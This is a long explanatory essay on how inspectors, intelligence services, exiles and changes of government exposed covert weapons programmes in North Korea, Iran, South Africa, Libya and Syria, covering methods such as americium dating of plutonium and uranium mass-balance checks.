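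Meanwhile, satellites photographed a long, narrow building at Yongbyon that looked like a plant for separating plutonium. Albright (2000), in *Presentations by David Albright*, recalls that analysts disagreed about it. The outer walls had windows, where a separation plant would normally have thick concrete. Some thought the building was a decoy that North Korea had put in plain view to gain bargaining power, and that the real plant was elsewhere.

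The IAEA officially knew of only one site that needed inspecting, a Soviet-supplied research reactor. During a preparatory visit in 1991, North Korean officials came to the chief inspector's room late at night and told him about several more, including the long building, which they called the Radiochemical Laboratory. In May 1992 North Korea formally declared that it had separated about 100 grams of plutonium there, far too little for a bomb, from damaged fuel rods in a single campaign in the spring of 1990.

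### Dating plutonium by its americium

The inspectors sampled the declared plutonium and the waste. They also took wipe samples from inside the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where workers handle freshly purified plutonium. The plant had no proper means of sampling its most radioactive waste, so technicians improvised, and some received excessive doses of radiation. The samples went to the IAEA's laboratory in Austria and to partner laboratories in Europe and the United States.

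Plutonium from a reactor is a mixture of isotopes, forms of one element that differ in mass. One of them, plutonium-241, has a half-life of about 14.3 years and decays into another element, americium-241. Purification removes almost all the americium, which then builds up again at a known rate. After *t* years, the number of americium-241 atoms for each remaining atom of plutonium-241 is 2^(t/14.3) − 1. This formula ignores the decay of americium-241, which is slow enough to be negligible over a few years.

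| Years since purification | Americium-241 atoms per 100 remaining plutonium-241 atoms |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 10.2 |
| 3 | 15.7 |

Suppose a laboratory tests three wipes in the spring of 1992 and finds 5, 10 and 16 americium atoms per 100 atoms of plutonium-241. A single reprocessing campaign in the spring of 1990 would explain only the second result. The IAEA's actual measurements pointed to separate operations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The method needs very little material because the ratio does not depend on the size of the sample.

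This kind of dating can give the wrong date. Residues from several batches may mix in one glove box and give an average date, which must fall between the dates of the oldest and newest batches. Plutonium also looks older than it is if purification leaves some americium behind. Leftover americium cannot make it look younger, so poor purification might explain the 1989 date but not the 1991 date.

### Plutonium and waste that did not match

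The second test compared the plutonium with the waste. Isotopes of one element behave almost identically in chemical processing, so plutonium extracted from a batch of fuel has the same isotopic mix as the traces left in the waste. The share of plutonium-240 rises the longer the fuel is irradiated, which helps to tell batches apart.

In an example with invented numbers, the declared plutonium contains 2.4 per cent plutonium-240, and the plutonium traces in the waste contain 3 per cent. The waste must then have come from other fuel, and the plutonium separated from that fuel must be somewhere. Separating the declared plutonium must also have left waste that the inspectors have not seen.

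The IAEA found a mismatch of this kind in both the waste and the glove boxes. Hans Blix, then its director general, told the Security Council that the plutonium and the waste were like "two gloves which don't match", and that there should be two more gloves to complete the pairs (IAEA (1993)). The fuel had also been irradiated for longer than North Korea claimed, so it should have yielded more plutonium.

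North Korea had an answer to each point. In an official memorandum circulated by its UN ambassador (Pak 1995, *Letter dated 21 March 1995 from the Permanent Representative*), it accused the IAEA of using an average irradiation figure for the fuel when it should have calculated separately for the damaged rods. North Korea also said its scientists had poured solution from a 1975 experiment into the waste tank, which could account for the odd isotopes there. Albright reports that some American and IAEA officials thought these explanations might cover a few of the discrepancies, but the glove-box results remained unexplained.

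North Korea may have allowed the samples because it did not know what a wipe could reveal. IAEA staff give this account in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an oral history from PNNL, an American government laboratory. The agency had only just acquired the technique, because of its work in Iraq. Albright also thinks the North Koreans were unprepared, and that traditional safeguards might have missed the discrepancies. The IAEA could not count on such surprise again, since any state that followed the dispute would learn what the samples could show.

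### The buried waste sites

A few kilograms of plutonium is no bigger than a fist, but Blix told the Security Council that separating each kilogram produces about 200 cubic metres of waste. It is therefore easier to detect hidden plutonium by looking for the waste.

In September 1992 the inspectors asked to see a building that the United States had told them about, about 150 metres east of the Radiochemical Laboratory. Their hosts drove them to a coal plant instead. After a weekend's wait they got into the right building, but they had to leave their equipment at a checkpoint. They saw one storey with military equipment in it and no sign of anything nuclear.

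American satellite images taken during construction showed that the building had two storeys. North Korea had since piled earth around the lower storey and turned it into a basement. The images also showed two trenches running to the laboratory, which suggested pipes for liquid waste. At a second site, early images showed a concrete structure with round and square holes, the usual pattern of waste stores at Soviet-supplied research reactors. Inspectors knew a similar one at Tuwaitha in Iraq. In later images, earth covered the structure, trees and shrubs grew on top, and the road was gone.

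Blix first asked for an informal visit to both sites, hoping that North Korea would find this easier to accept. When that failed, he requested a special inspection on 9 February 1993. The IAEA had never used this power against an undeclared site. Later that month its Board of Governors viewed the satellite images in closed session. On 25 February the Board called on North Korea, without a vote, to let the inspectors in.

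North Korea said that the sites were military and the images forged, and that the IAEA was helping a hostile power to spy. On 12 March it announced that it would withdraw from the treaty. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) shows that this finding rested on North Korea's refusal to allow access. The Board found that the agency could not verify that no plutonium had been diverted to weapons, but it did not find that any had been.

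Refusing access to a military site is weak evidence by itself, because many innocent states would do the same. North Korea's refusal counted for more because the samples had already given inspectors a specific reason to look for undeclared waste.

The Security Council's response in May was mild. It voted 13 to 0, with China and Pakistan abstaining, to "invite" North Korea to meet its obligations, according to a history of the IAEA (Fischer 1997, in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*). In June, a day before the withdrawal was due to take effect, the United States persuaded North Korea to suspend it. The inspectors still did not get into the waste sites.

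### Grams or kilograms

The IAEA could not determine from the samples how much plutonium was missing. Undeclared fuel from the research reactor would have yielded a few tens of grams at most, while fuel from the larger reactor that American intelligence had discovered could have yielded several kilograms.

Albright estimated how much plutonium the larger reactor could have supplied. The isotopes in the IAEA's samples implied that each tonne of fuel held 0.27 to 0.30 kilograms of plutonium. American officials said the reactor had shut down for about 70 days in 1989, which was long enough to remove at least half the core with one refuelling machine and perhaps all of it with two. Between 25 and 50 tonnes of fuel would have contained 7 to 14 kilograms of plutonium, enough for one or two bombs. The estimate's weak point is its assumption that North Korea unloaded the reactor during the shutdown.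 North Korea said it had removed only a few damaged rods.

The fuel could have settled the question. When North Korea emptied the reactor in May 1994, the IAEA asked to select a few hundred rods from known positions, to test whether they had been there since 1986. North Korea refused and removed the fuel so fast that by 2 June the agency said it could no longer select the rods it needed. That October the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework, which froze plutonium production in return for oil and two modern reactors. The American government had decided that stopping production was more urgent than accounting for the plutonium already made, and the agreement put off any inspection of the waste sites, in practice for at least five years.

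In 2008 North Korea handed over thousands of pages of records and denied having separated a significant amount of plutonium before 2003. Albright, who had earlier estimated that it might have separated enough for a bomb, said the records were consistent and would be very hard to forge. Lewis, in *North Korean Reprocessing Campaigns*, still finds the old evidence suspicious but does not think it proves that North Korea had enough for a bomb. He notes that the State Department's intelligence bureau had dissented from the official estimate of one or two weapons.

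The samples are therefore good evidence that the 1992 declaration was incomplete, but much weaker evidence that North Korea had a bomb's worth of plutonium at the time. *Detect, Dismantle, and Disarm* attributes the unfinished investigation to North Korea's unwillingness to cooperate, not to any limitation in the inspectors' techniques.

### How the enrichment programme became known

Samples wiped from glove boxes in a plutonium plant cannot reveal centrifuges in another building. In the 2000s American intelligence reported signs that North Korea was also trying to enrich uranium, which would give it a second route to a bomb. In 2002 President George W. Bush's administration accused North Korea of violating the Agreed Framework, and on 14 November the United States and its allies suspended the oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors and began separating plutonium again, according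 to *Did North Korea Cheat*.

The accusation that North Korea was interested in enrichment turned out to be right, but acting on it had serious consequences. The IAEA had been monitoring about 8,000 used fuel rods at Yongbyon since 1994. In 2003 North Korea reprocessed them and obtained, by Albright's estimate, 20 to 28 kilograms of plutonium, far more than the amount in dispute since 1992.

North Korea acknowledged an enrichment programme in 2009 and said it was for reactor fuel. In November 2010 it showed visiting American experts a newly built centrifuge plant at Yongbyon. It claimed the plant was running, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons*, nobody independently confirmed this. American officials thought there were probably other, secret plants.

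Intelligence agencies had raised the suspicion, but North Korea itself revealed the plant to the public. A government that wants others to take its nuclear programme seriously has a reason to show some of it and can still hide the rest.

### The defector who said 12 kilograms

In May 1994 Kim Dai-ho, a former official at a North Korean reprocessing plant, defected to South Korea. He said his government had secretly extracted 12 kilograms of plutonium, according to a 1994 report by WISE, an anti-nuclear news service.

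He could not have raised the first suspicion, because the IAEA's samples had already raised it almost two years earlier. His figure falls within Albright's range, but this is weak support for it, because the CIA's estimate of one or two weapons had leaked in 1993. An impostor, or an honest man repeating a rumour, could have given a similar number. An official at one plant might also have known about his own work without knowing the national total. If North Korea's 2008 records are genuine, his figure was wrong by a factor of more than a hundred. Nobody has inspected the waste that could show which figure is right.

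Insiders may have contributed more in secret. Albright writes that intelligence agencies gave the IAEA other information that increased its suspicions, but does not say where it came from.

### What outsiders could see in 2026

IAEA inspectors have had no access to North Korea since 2009, so the agency relies on satellite images and open sources. In August 2025 the IAEA reported a new building at Yongbyon that resembled a known enrichment plant at Kangson, near Pyongyang, according to The Korea Daily's *North Korea may be expanding uranium enrichment, international atomic watchdog warns*. Construction had begun in December 2024.

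North Korea then supplied the missing evidence in June 2026, when state media published photographs of its leader, Kim Jong Un, visiting a new enrichment plant. The IAEA compared them with satellite images taken during construction and identified the building as Yongbyon's second enrichment plant, with room for up to 28 cascades (linked groups of centrifuges). The Straits Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* also reported signs that an annex at Kangson had started operating in January. The agency could not confirm how many centrifuges each cascade contained, how well they performed or how much they ran (Financial News (2026)).

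In 1992 the IAEA had to wait for Washington to share its satellite images, but private analysts can now find such sites themselves. In September 2026 analysts at NK News, a specialist news service, reported that North Korea was enlarging the original Yongbyon plant, and the IAEA's director general announced it two months later (Zwirko, 2026, *UN watchdog voices ‘serious concern’ over upgrades at North Korean nuclear site*).

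Even the number of uranium enrichment plants is uncertain. The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) lists three places where outsiders believe North Korea enriches uranium: Yongbyon, Kangson and Kusong. South Korea's unification minister said in 2025 that four plants were running every day, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026).

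## Iran: an exile group, intelligence services and inspectors

Iran hid its first enrichment plant, at Natanz, until an exile group announced it in Washington in August 2002. The group still gets much of the credit for exposing Iran's nuclear programme, although American intelligence had probably suspected the site for months. Inspectors, rather than the exiles or the Americans, showed in 2003 that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement, partly with wipe samples from a workshop in Tehran.

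### The press conference of August 2002

The National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI) is the political wing of the Mojahedin-e Khalq (MEK), a movement that wants to overthrow the Islamic Republic. In 2002 the MEK had fighters in Saddam Hussein's Iraq, and the United States listed it as a terrorist organisation.

On 14 August the NCRI's Washington spokesman described two secret sites in *Remarks by Alireza Jafarzadeh on New Information on Top Secret Projects* (Jafarzadeh, 2002). He said the first was near a village on the old road from Kashan to Natanz, with an anti-desertification scheme as cover. Builders had been working there for two years, he said, and would finish in three months. The project operated through a front company, Kala-Electric, and he gave its street address in Tehran and its director's name. The other site, on a river bank near Arak, was a heavy water project. Heavy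 water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, lets a reactor run on natural uranium, and such reactors are well suited to making plutonium.

Jafarzadeh was right that Iran was secretly building nuclear facilities at Natanz and Arak, and right about the purpose of Arak. But his published remarks do not explain what Natanz was for, and reporters misunderstood it. Al Bawaba's *Opposition group* (2002) described it as a nuclear fuel plant with a research laboratory. Iran was actually building a uranium enrichment plant, which is more worrying because the same machines can make material for a bomb.

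He also said that Iran could test a nuclear weapon within several years and led its region in producing biological weapons. Iran has not tested a nuclear weapon in the 24 years since, and nobody has confirmed the claim about biological weapons.

The Institute for Science and International Security used the NCRI's directions to find both sites on commercial satellite images. In December 2002 Corey Hinderstein of the institute was the first to say publicly that Natanz was a centrifuge plant.

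### Where the exiles got their information

Other outsiders knew about the sites before the exiles did. Jeffrey Lewis sets out the evidence in Arms Control Wonk's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006). The journalist Mark Hibbs reported in December 2002 that American analysts had grown more suspicious of both sites over about the previous year because of satellite images and Iran's purchases abroad. About six months before his article, the United States had given the IAEA the exact coordinates. The IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, confirmed the date of that briefing to the Associated Press. His confirmation is better evidence than American officials' later claims that they already knew everything the MEK revealed, because those officials had reputations to defend. It also contradicts a Reuters report that the IAEA had not known about the sites in August.

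The first American clue may have come from an insider. Lewis cites the journalist Ron Suskind, who wrote in a book that American intelligence had recruited Urs Tinner, a member of the A. Q. Khan network that sold Iran centrifuge technology. Lewis infers that this helps explain how much Washington knew. Published evidence does not show what Tinner said about Natanz.

It is much less clear how the NCRI found out. The group credited the MEK's network inside Iran and, according to Al Bawaba, cited sources in the Iranian government. Lewis believes someone leaked the American findings to the NCRI. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Revelations from inside Iran*, many people believe Israeli intelligence supplied the evidence, but the newspaper offers no proof.

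Jafarzadeh's local details support the group's own account. He described a quarrel between the Atomic Energy Organization and the Kashan governor's office, which had not been told about the project, and said guards had turned away a senior provincial official. Satellite images could not have revealed the quarrel, but a foreign service with agents in the area could have heard about it.

The mistake about Natanz does not help decide between the accounts. Lewis takes it as a sign of second-hand information, but a builder or local official who knew where the site was might not have known its purpose. The group may also have combined a foreign tip with gossip from its own contacts.

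Whoever supplied the information, the press conference forced Iran to answer questions about the sites publicly, and Iran confirmed that they existed. The IAEA had received the coordinates in a secret briefing about two months earlier, but that briefing had not yet had the same effect.

### The workshop in Tehran

Natanz was not yet proof of a violation, because the rules Iran then followed required it to report a new plant only 180 days before bringing nuclear material into it. When ElBaradei visited in February 2003, Iran had installed more than 100 of about 1,000 planned centrifuge casings in a pilot plant, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Iran Nuclear Update* (2003). Iran planned to install more than 50,000 centrifuges in the main halls.

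Iran said it had developed these machines from published research and computer simulations, without testing them with uranium. The IAEA's experts did not believe that anyone could get so far without doing so. If Iran had run such tests, it had used nuclear material in secret and broken its agreement.

The inspectors asked to take samples at a workshop belonging to the Kalaye Electric Company in Tehran, evidently the firm that Jafarzadeh had called Kala-Electric. Iran at first refused, and by the time it agreed, in August 2003, it had extensively renovated the building. The samples still contained particles of enriched uranium, and samples from Natanz also contained highly enriched particles.

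In October Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges with uranium gas at Kalaye between 1999 and 2002. It also admitted to enriching uranium with lasers and separating a small amount of plutonium. Earlier that year it had acknowledged importing 1.8 tonnes of uranium in 1991 without telling the IAEA.

The highly enriched particles looked like evidence that Iran had already made material close to weapons grade. Iran said the particles had arrived on second-hand centrifuge parts bought abroad. In 2005 the IAEA compared them with particles on components from Pakistan, and the results largely supported Iran's explanation. The samples helped to expose a false history of the programme but did not show that Iran had produced highly enriched uranium.

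The laser work shows that a single visit can miss past enrichment. According to the Arms Control Association, IAEA inspectors visited sites in 2003 that Iran had previously closed to the agency. At one of them, Lashkar Ab'ad, they saw a laser laboratory but found no enrichment work. Iran later admitted that it had enriched uranium with lasers there and had removed the equipment before the inspectors came.

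Adler (2010), in *Iran and the IAEA*, calls the IAEA's investigation of Iran one of the most intensive in the agency's history. The IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council in February 2006. But as of May 2015 the agency had not said definitively that Iran had pursued nuclear weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2015).

### The exile group's record

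The NCRI continued to announce secret sites, with mixed results. *Iranian Opposition Claims Tehran is Developing Nuclear Weapons* records Jafarzadeh's claims in the summer of 2003 that Iran had hidden a pilot enrichment plant in the Kolahdouz military complex, west of Tehran, and was building a plant at Ardakan to treat uranium. IAEA inspectors went to Kolahdouz that October and saw no enrichment work. Iran did build a uranium ore plant at Ardakan.

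In 2010 the MEK claimed to have found a secret nuclear site near Qazvin. In response, a State Department spokesman described the group's past statements about Iranian facilities as "some accurate, some not", according to The Nation's *What the 'Wall Street Journal' and the MEK Get Very Wrong*.

In February 2015, while Iran was negotiating limits on its programme, the NCRI said there was another hidden enrichment site in Tehran, which it called Lavizan-3. Its evidence included a photograph of a heavy door that supposedly protected the underground halls. Researchers found the same picture on the website of an Iranian company that sells safes.

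The exile group had an obvious motive to make Iran look dangerous and faced few consequences if it was wrong. Its claims were still worth checking, as the discovery of the Kalaye workshop shows.

### Fordow

Late in 2005 the NCRI said that Iran was digging tunnels for missile and nuclear work at more than a dozen places, including one near the city of Qom. The claim was vague, but the tunnels near Qom turned out to contain a uranium enrichment plant, Fordow, which Iran was building inside a mountain on a military base.

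On 21 September 2009 Iran told the IAEA in a short letter that it was building a second enrichment plant. Four days later President Barack Obama, with the leaders of Britain and France, publicly disclosed the plant's existence. American officials said they had known about the site for several years and had kept quiet while they built a case that would convince other governments. They believed Iran wrote the letter because it had learned that they knew about the site.

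Satellites could show the tunnels and construction, but tunnels on a military base can have many purposes. A recruited source may have revealed what these were for. Citing intelligence officials, the New York Times reported in 2023 that Alireza Akbari, a former Iranian deputy defence minister, had told Britain about Fordow, and that Britain shared the information with Israel in 2008. Iran had hanged Akbari for spying that January. He said in a recording that interrogators had tortured him into confessing, and Britain has not confirmed that he worked for it.

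Inspectors entered Fordow in October 2009 and found room for about 3,000 centrifuges, none of them yet installed. That many could produce enough highly enriched uranium for roughly one bomb a year, but fuelling a power station would have taken far more, as Iran's plans for over 50,000 at Natanz suggest. The plant's size supported the suspicion that Iran meant it for weapons but did not prove it.

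Iran's legal violation was reporting the site too late. In 2003 it had agreed to report any new nuclear facility as soon as it decided to build one. It renounced that agreement in 2007, and the IAEA replied that no state could do so on its own. Iran said it had chosen the site for enrichment only in the second half of 2007, but the IAEA had satellite images of construction there between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006. The images could not show what Iran then intended to put in the tunnels.

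### The archive from the Tehran warehouse

In January 2018 agents of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, broke into a warehouse in Tehran and took about 55,000 pages of documents and 183 compact discs. The agents reportedly knew which of the 32 safes to open, which suggests someone with access had helped them. The United States Institute of Peace lists the raid with cyberattacks, assassinations and explosions among the tactics Israel has allegedly used against Iran's nuclear programme.

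The Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, presented the material that April, days before the United States left the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's programme. The papers described an organised effort to design and build nuclear weapons, which Iran had largely stopped in 2003. Iran called them forgeries. In December 2015 the IAEA had already reported the main finding, that Iran had coordinated work on a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003. The archive added details that inspectors could check, including the locations of former sites.

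In September 2018 Netanyahu also said that Iran had stored nuclear equipment and material in a warehouse at Turquzabad, in Tehran. Iranian media said it was a carpet-cleaning business. Satellite images showed containers leaving the site before inspectors took samples early in 2019 and found particles of processed uranium. Iran delayed inspectors' access to two other old sites, at Varamin and Marivan, for months in 2020. Samples from both also contained uranium particles.

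The samples provided better evidence than the documents alone, since a forger in Israel could not easily have put uranium in the ground at sites inside Iran. They did not prove that every page was authentic, and they provided little information about warhead designs. They were also stronger evidence against Iran at some sites than at others. In 2023 the IAEA accepted that an old mine might explain the particles at Marivan and had no further questions about that site.

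In May 2025 the IAEA concluded that Turquzabad, Varamin and a third site, Lavisan-Shian, had belonged to an undeclared nuclear programme that Iran ran until the early 2000s. Uncovering this part of the programme had taken more than twenty years. On 12 June the agency's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement.

The table gives the most likely source at each stage for the episodes so far.

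| Episode | Suspicion | Identification | Location | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz and Arak | American intelligence, from purchases and satellite images | American intelligence in secret; in public, the NCRI for Arak and a private institute for Natanz | American intelligence in secret, the NCRI in public | Iran's confirmation and IAEA visits |
| Centrifuge tests at Kalaye | IAEA experts who doubted Iran's account | IAEA experts | The NCRI had published the company's name | IAEA samples, then Iran's admission |
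| Fordow | Western intelligence, with an early NCRI claim about tunnels | Reportedly a British recruited source | Western intelligence | Iran's letter and an IAEA visit |
| Old weapons sites | Earlier intelligence and IAEA inquiries | Stolen documents | Stolen documents and Israeli intelligence | IAEA samples |

### The strikes of June 2025 and the missing uranium

On the day of the board's finding, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, 13 June, but Israel began bombing that morning, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The United States joined the attack on 22 June. Over twelve days, the two countries destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants the IAEA knew to be operating, two at Natanz and one at Fordow.

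The IAEA estimates that Iran then had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent. This contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope needed for a bomb. The agency assumes 25 kilograms per bomb, so the stock would be enough for about ten if Iran enriched it further. Enriching natural uranium to 60 per cent takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade, so a small hidden plant could do the rest.

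The IAEA's guidelines require it to check such material every month, according to Reuters' *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock long overdue, IAEA report says* (2025). In September 2025 Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on steps towards resuming inspections, but by November Iran considered the agreement void. Inspectors did return to many facilities that the bombing had missed, according to an IAEA statement (2025).

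A second war began on 28 February 2026, when American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Nuclear sites were attacked again. France, Germany, Britain and the United States said in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026) that Iran had given the IAEA no information about any of its declared facilities or material in the months after the war began. In September the agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Arab News reported that inspectors visited only the Bushehr power station that month.

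Khamenei's death has not opened the programme to inspectors. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reports that on 15 November 2026 the deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, ruled out access to the bombed sites until the war had definitively ended and Iran's conditions were met. He suspected that the request for inspections was meant to measure how well American weapons had worked. A state that expects more air strikes has a reason to hide the damage even if it has moved nothing. The four governments had already responded to such concerns in September, saying that the IAEA saw no technical or safety reason to keep inspectors out and that war did not suspend Iran's obligations.

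The IAEA tracked a convoy that apparently took a substantial amount of uranium away from Fordow shortly before the June war. According to Newsmax's *IAEA Report* (2026), the agency confirmed for the first time in February 2026 that Iran had stored highly enriched uranium in tunnels at Isfahan, which seemed to have survived the bombing, and reported regular vehicle traffic at the entrance.

The IAEA's Rafael Grossi said in March that the tunnels at Isfahan had held a little over 200 kilograms of the uranium at the last inspection and that some was also at Natanz. He called it a "widespread assumption" that the Isfahan material was still there, because satellite images had shown no sign of a transfer, according to The National's *Iran's uranium stockpile probably intact in Isfahan, IAEA's Grossi says* (2026). But he has also compared the storage cylinders to scuba tanks, and analysts studying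 satellite images of vehicles could easily miss a few of those. Nobody outside Iran has verified how much uranium survived or where all of it is.

Iran has told the IAEA that its new enrichment plant exists but has not given the exact location. Diplomats believe it is in the Isfahan tunnels. As of November 2026, the agency did not know whether the plant contained nuclear material. Grossi told the Security Council on 28 October that the IAEA had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities. That is reassuring about Natanz and Fordow, but it does not show whether work is under way inside the new plant, which inspectors have never seen.

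The IAEA has said that it has no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme, but it also cannot verify that Iran has kept its uranium out of weapons. The present suspicion has therefore not moved to any of the later stages of disclosure. An insider might be able to say what has happened in the tunnels, but only inspectors could weigh and sample the uranium.

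## South Africa, Libya and Syria: what changes of government revealed

Rulers expose a covert programme only when they expect to gain more from openness than from secrecy. South Africa, Libya and Syria reached that point in different ways. South Africa's last white government secretly dismantled its nuclear bombs before announcing that it had built them. Libya's ruler changed his policy and stayed in power, while in Syria rebels drove the ruler out. By contrast, the death of Iran's supreme leader in 2026 did not open the country's nuclear sites, because his government survived him.

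### South Africa's six bombs

South Africa's government approved work on a nuclear explosive in 1974, and from 1978 a pilot plant near Pretoria produced highly enriched uranium. The country had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept IAEA inspectors out of the plant.

Foreign governments were suspicious early on. In August 1977 the Soviet Union told the United States that its satellites had spotted preparations for a nuclear test in the Kalahari Desert. American images confirmed this, and South Africa abandoned the site under Western pressure while denying that it had planned a test. In September 1979 an American satellite recorded a double flash of light, the usual sign of a nuclear explosion, over the ocean far to the south. A White House panel thought the signal probably had another cause. Many specialists disagree, and most of them suspect an Israeli test, perhaps with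 South African help.

Moscow also had a recruited source, Dieter Gerhardt, a senior South African naval officer who spied for the Soviet Union for about twenty years until his arrest in 1983. He later spoke about his country's nuclear dealings with Israel, but it is not publicly known whether his information led Soviet satellites to the test site.

Outsiders therefore knew where the enrichment plant was and had good reason to think it served a weapons programme, but not how many bombs South Africa had built. F. W. de Klerk, who became president in September 1989, had the bombs dismantled. South Africa joined the treaty in July 1991 as a state without nuclear weapons and declared its enriched uranium to the IAEA without mentioning that much of it had come from bombs. On 24 March 1993 de Klerk told parliament that the country had built six bombs and had planned a seventh.

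De Klerk said that the threat to South Africa had receded because Cuban troops were leaving Angola and the Cold War was ending. Many observers suspect that his government also did not want to leave nuclear weapons to the African National Congress, which was likely to win the first election open to all races. Joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty before the handover also bound the next government to its terms.

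### How the IAEA checked the declaration

Since the bombs no longer existed, the inspectors had to find out whether South Africa had declared all the uranium it had enriched. Enrichment concentrates uranium-235 but does not create or destroy it, so all the uranium-235 that enters a plant in natural uranium must leave in either the enriched product or the depleted waste, known as tails.

In an example with invented numbers, a plant takes in 100 tonnes of natural uranium, which contains 711 kilograms of uranium-235. The state declares 300 kilograms of product enriched to 90 per cent, which accounts for 270 kilograms of the uranium-235. The other 441 kilograms should be in the tails, which would then be 0.44 per cent uranium-235. If inspectors measure 0.40 per cent instead, about 42 kilograms are missing. That would be enough for 47 kilograms of undeclared product, most of the roughly 55 kilograms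 used in each South African bomb. An error of only 0.04 percentage points in measuring the tails can therefore make it seem that the state has hidden almost enough uranium for a bomb.

The IAEA found an apparent discrepancy when it did this calculation for the pilot plant. It compared the plant's operating records with what staff told it and concluded that the declared stock was consistent with what the plant could have produced. After de Klerk's announcement, inspectors also checked the records of the dismantling and saw workers make the Kalahari test shafts unusable.

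The word "consistent" leaves room for error, and the inspectors depended on records that the state had kept, but South Africa wanted them to succeed. *Detect, Dismantle, and Disarm* found that inspectors finished their work reasonably quickly in South Africa and Libya, where the state and the agency wanted the same thing, while the investigations in Iraq and North Korea were prolonged or ended unfinished.

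The government had destroyed the bombs' design drawings and most of the policy papers before the announcement, partly to stop the designs from spreading. The production logs survived, so the IAEA could check how much uranium South Africa had made. It is now much harder to check why the country built the bombs or who helped.

### Project Coast

De Klerk did not announce Project Coast, a secret chemical and biological weapons programme that the army had started in 1981 under Wouter Basson, a cardiologist and army officer. It worked through front companies that looked like private laboratories. South Africa had been a member of the Biological Weapons Convention since 1975, so an offensive biological programme was illegal in a way that the bombs were not. The work also implicated individuals in poisonings. These may be the reasons the government confessed to the bombs but closed Project Coast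 quietly.

American and British diplomats raised the programme privately in 1994, but most of what the public knows about it came out because of a drugs case. In January 1997, almost three years after Nelson Mandela became president, police arrested Basson in Pretoria on suspicion of selling ecstasy. They then found trunks of papers from the project, which was supposed to have destroyed its paper records.

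The Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which Mandela's government had set up to investigate abuses under apartheid, held hearings on the programme in mid-1998. Scientists described cigarettes and chocolates laced with anthrax or botulinum toxin, and research meant to reduce the fertility of black people. The government had asked for closed hearings because it feared the details would help others make such weapons. The commission refused but withheld some technical documents.

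Basson did not seek amnesty, and a court acquitted him of all charges in 2002. The programme certainly existed, but some of the worst claims about its aims come mainly from the testimony of former staff. The discovery of the trunks also depended on luck. Mandela's government had been in office for years and knew about the programme, but without the drugs arrest the trunks might have stayed hidden.

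### Libya's change of policy in 2003

Libya joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975 but began secret nuclear work in the early 1980s. It revived the effort in 1995 and bought centrifuge technology from A. Q. Khan, a metallurgist who had led Pakistan's enrichment programme and also ran a smuggling network.

In March 2003, as the United States prepared to invade Iraq, Libyan officials approached MI6 and offered to discuss their weapons programmes. Secret talks with Britain and the United States went on for nine months. In October, American and British intelligence had the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship bound for Libya, diverted to Italy. It carried thousands of centrifuge parts made in Malaysia. Libya soon let American and British experts visit its weapons sites, and on 19 December it publicly gave up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes.

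The seizure depended at least partly on people inside the network. Urs Tinner, the Swiss engineer who may have given Washington early information about Iran, had supervised production at the Malaysian factory. He said on Swiss television in 2009 that he had tipped off the CIA about the shipment. His father and brother also worked for Khan and reportedly helped the CIA. Tinner was facing prosecution in Switzerland at the time, so he had an interest in presenting himself as an informant. But the agencies had picked out five containers on one ship, which is hard without inside information.

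Accounts differ on whether the seizure caused Libya's change of policy. American officials involved in the talks say that Libya was evasive about its nuclear work until the ship was stopped. Others point out that Libya had been trying to end its isolation since the 1990s and had offered to discuss chemical weapons years earlier. The talks began seven months before the seizure, so it cannot have started them, but it made the enrichment programme very hard to deny.

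Libya then gave the IAEA access to its sites and handed over nuclear warhead drawings it had received from the network. Its programme turned out to be far from producing a bomb, with most of the centrifuge parts still in boxes. The IAEA had found none of this through routine inspection.

The Swiss government destroyed files from the Tinner case that contained evidence about the network, saying that they included designs for nuclear weapons. Critics in Switzerland suspected that it also wanted to protect the CIA. The IAEA had seen the most sensitive papers, but the destruction made it harder to establish in court what the informants had done.

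### The shells Libya kept back

Libya joined the Chemical Weapons Convention early in 2004 and declared about 25 tonnes of mustard agent, a liquid that blisters the skin and lungs. It said it had no filled munitions. OPCW inspectors visited the declared sites and supervised destruction there for seven years.

Libyan rebels overthrew Muammar Gaddafi in 2011. On 1 November the new authorities told the OPCW that they had found chemical weapons he had not declared. In January 2012 inspectors confirmed that several hundred artillery shells and a few aerial bombs contained mustard agent. Libya finished destroying them in early 2014.

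Gaddafi had kept back only a little more than a tonne of chemical agent, but he did so during what governments regarded as a model case of disarmament, and inspectors who were in the country the whole time did not find it. Libya had cooperated on many points, which probably made it seem less likely to be hiding anything. A ruler who changes his policy can still choose what to disclose, while his successors have no stake in defending his earlier declaration.

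### Syria's declaration and the OPCW's questions

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 to avert American air strikes after a nerve agent attack on Eastern Ghouta, near Damascus. Bashar al-Assad's government declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and 26 locations. All the declared chemicals left the country in 2014, and other states destroyed them.

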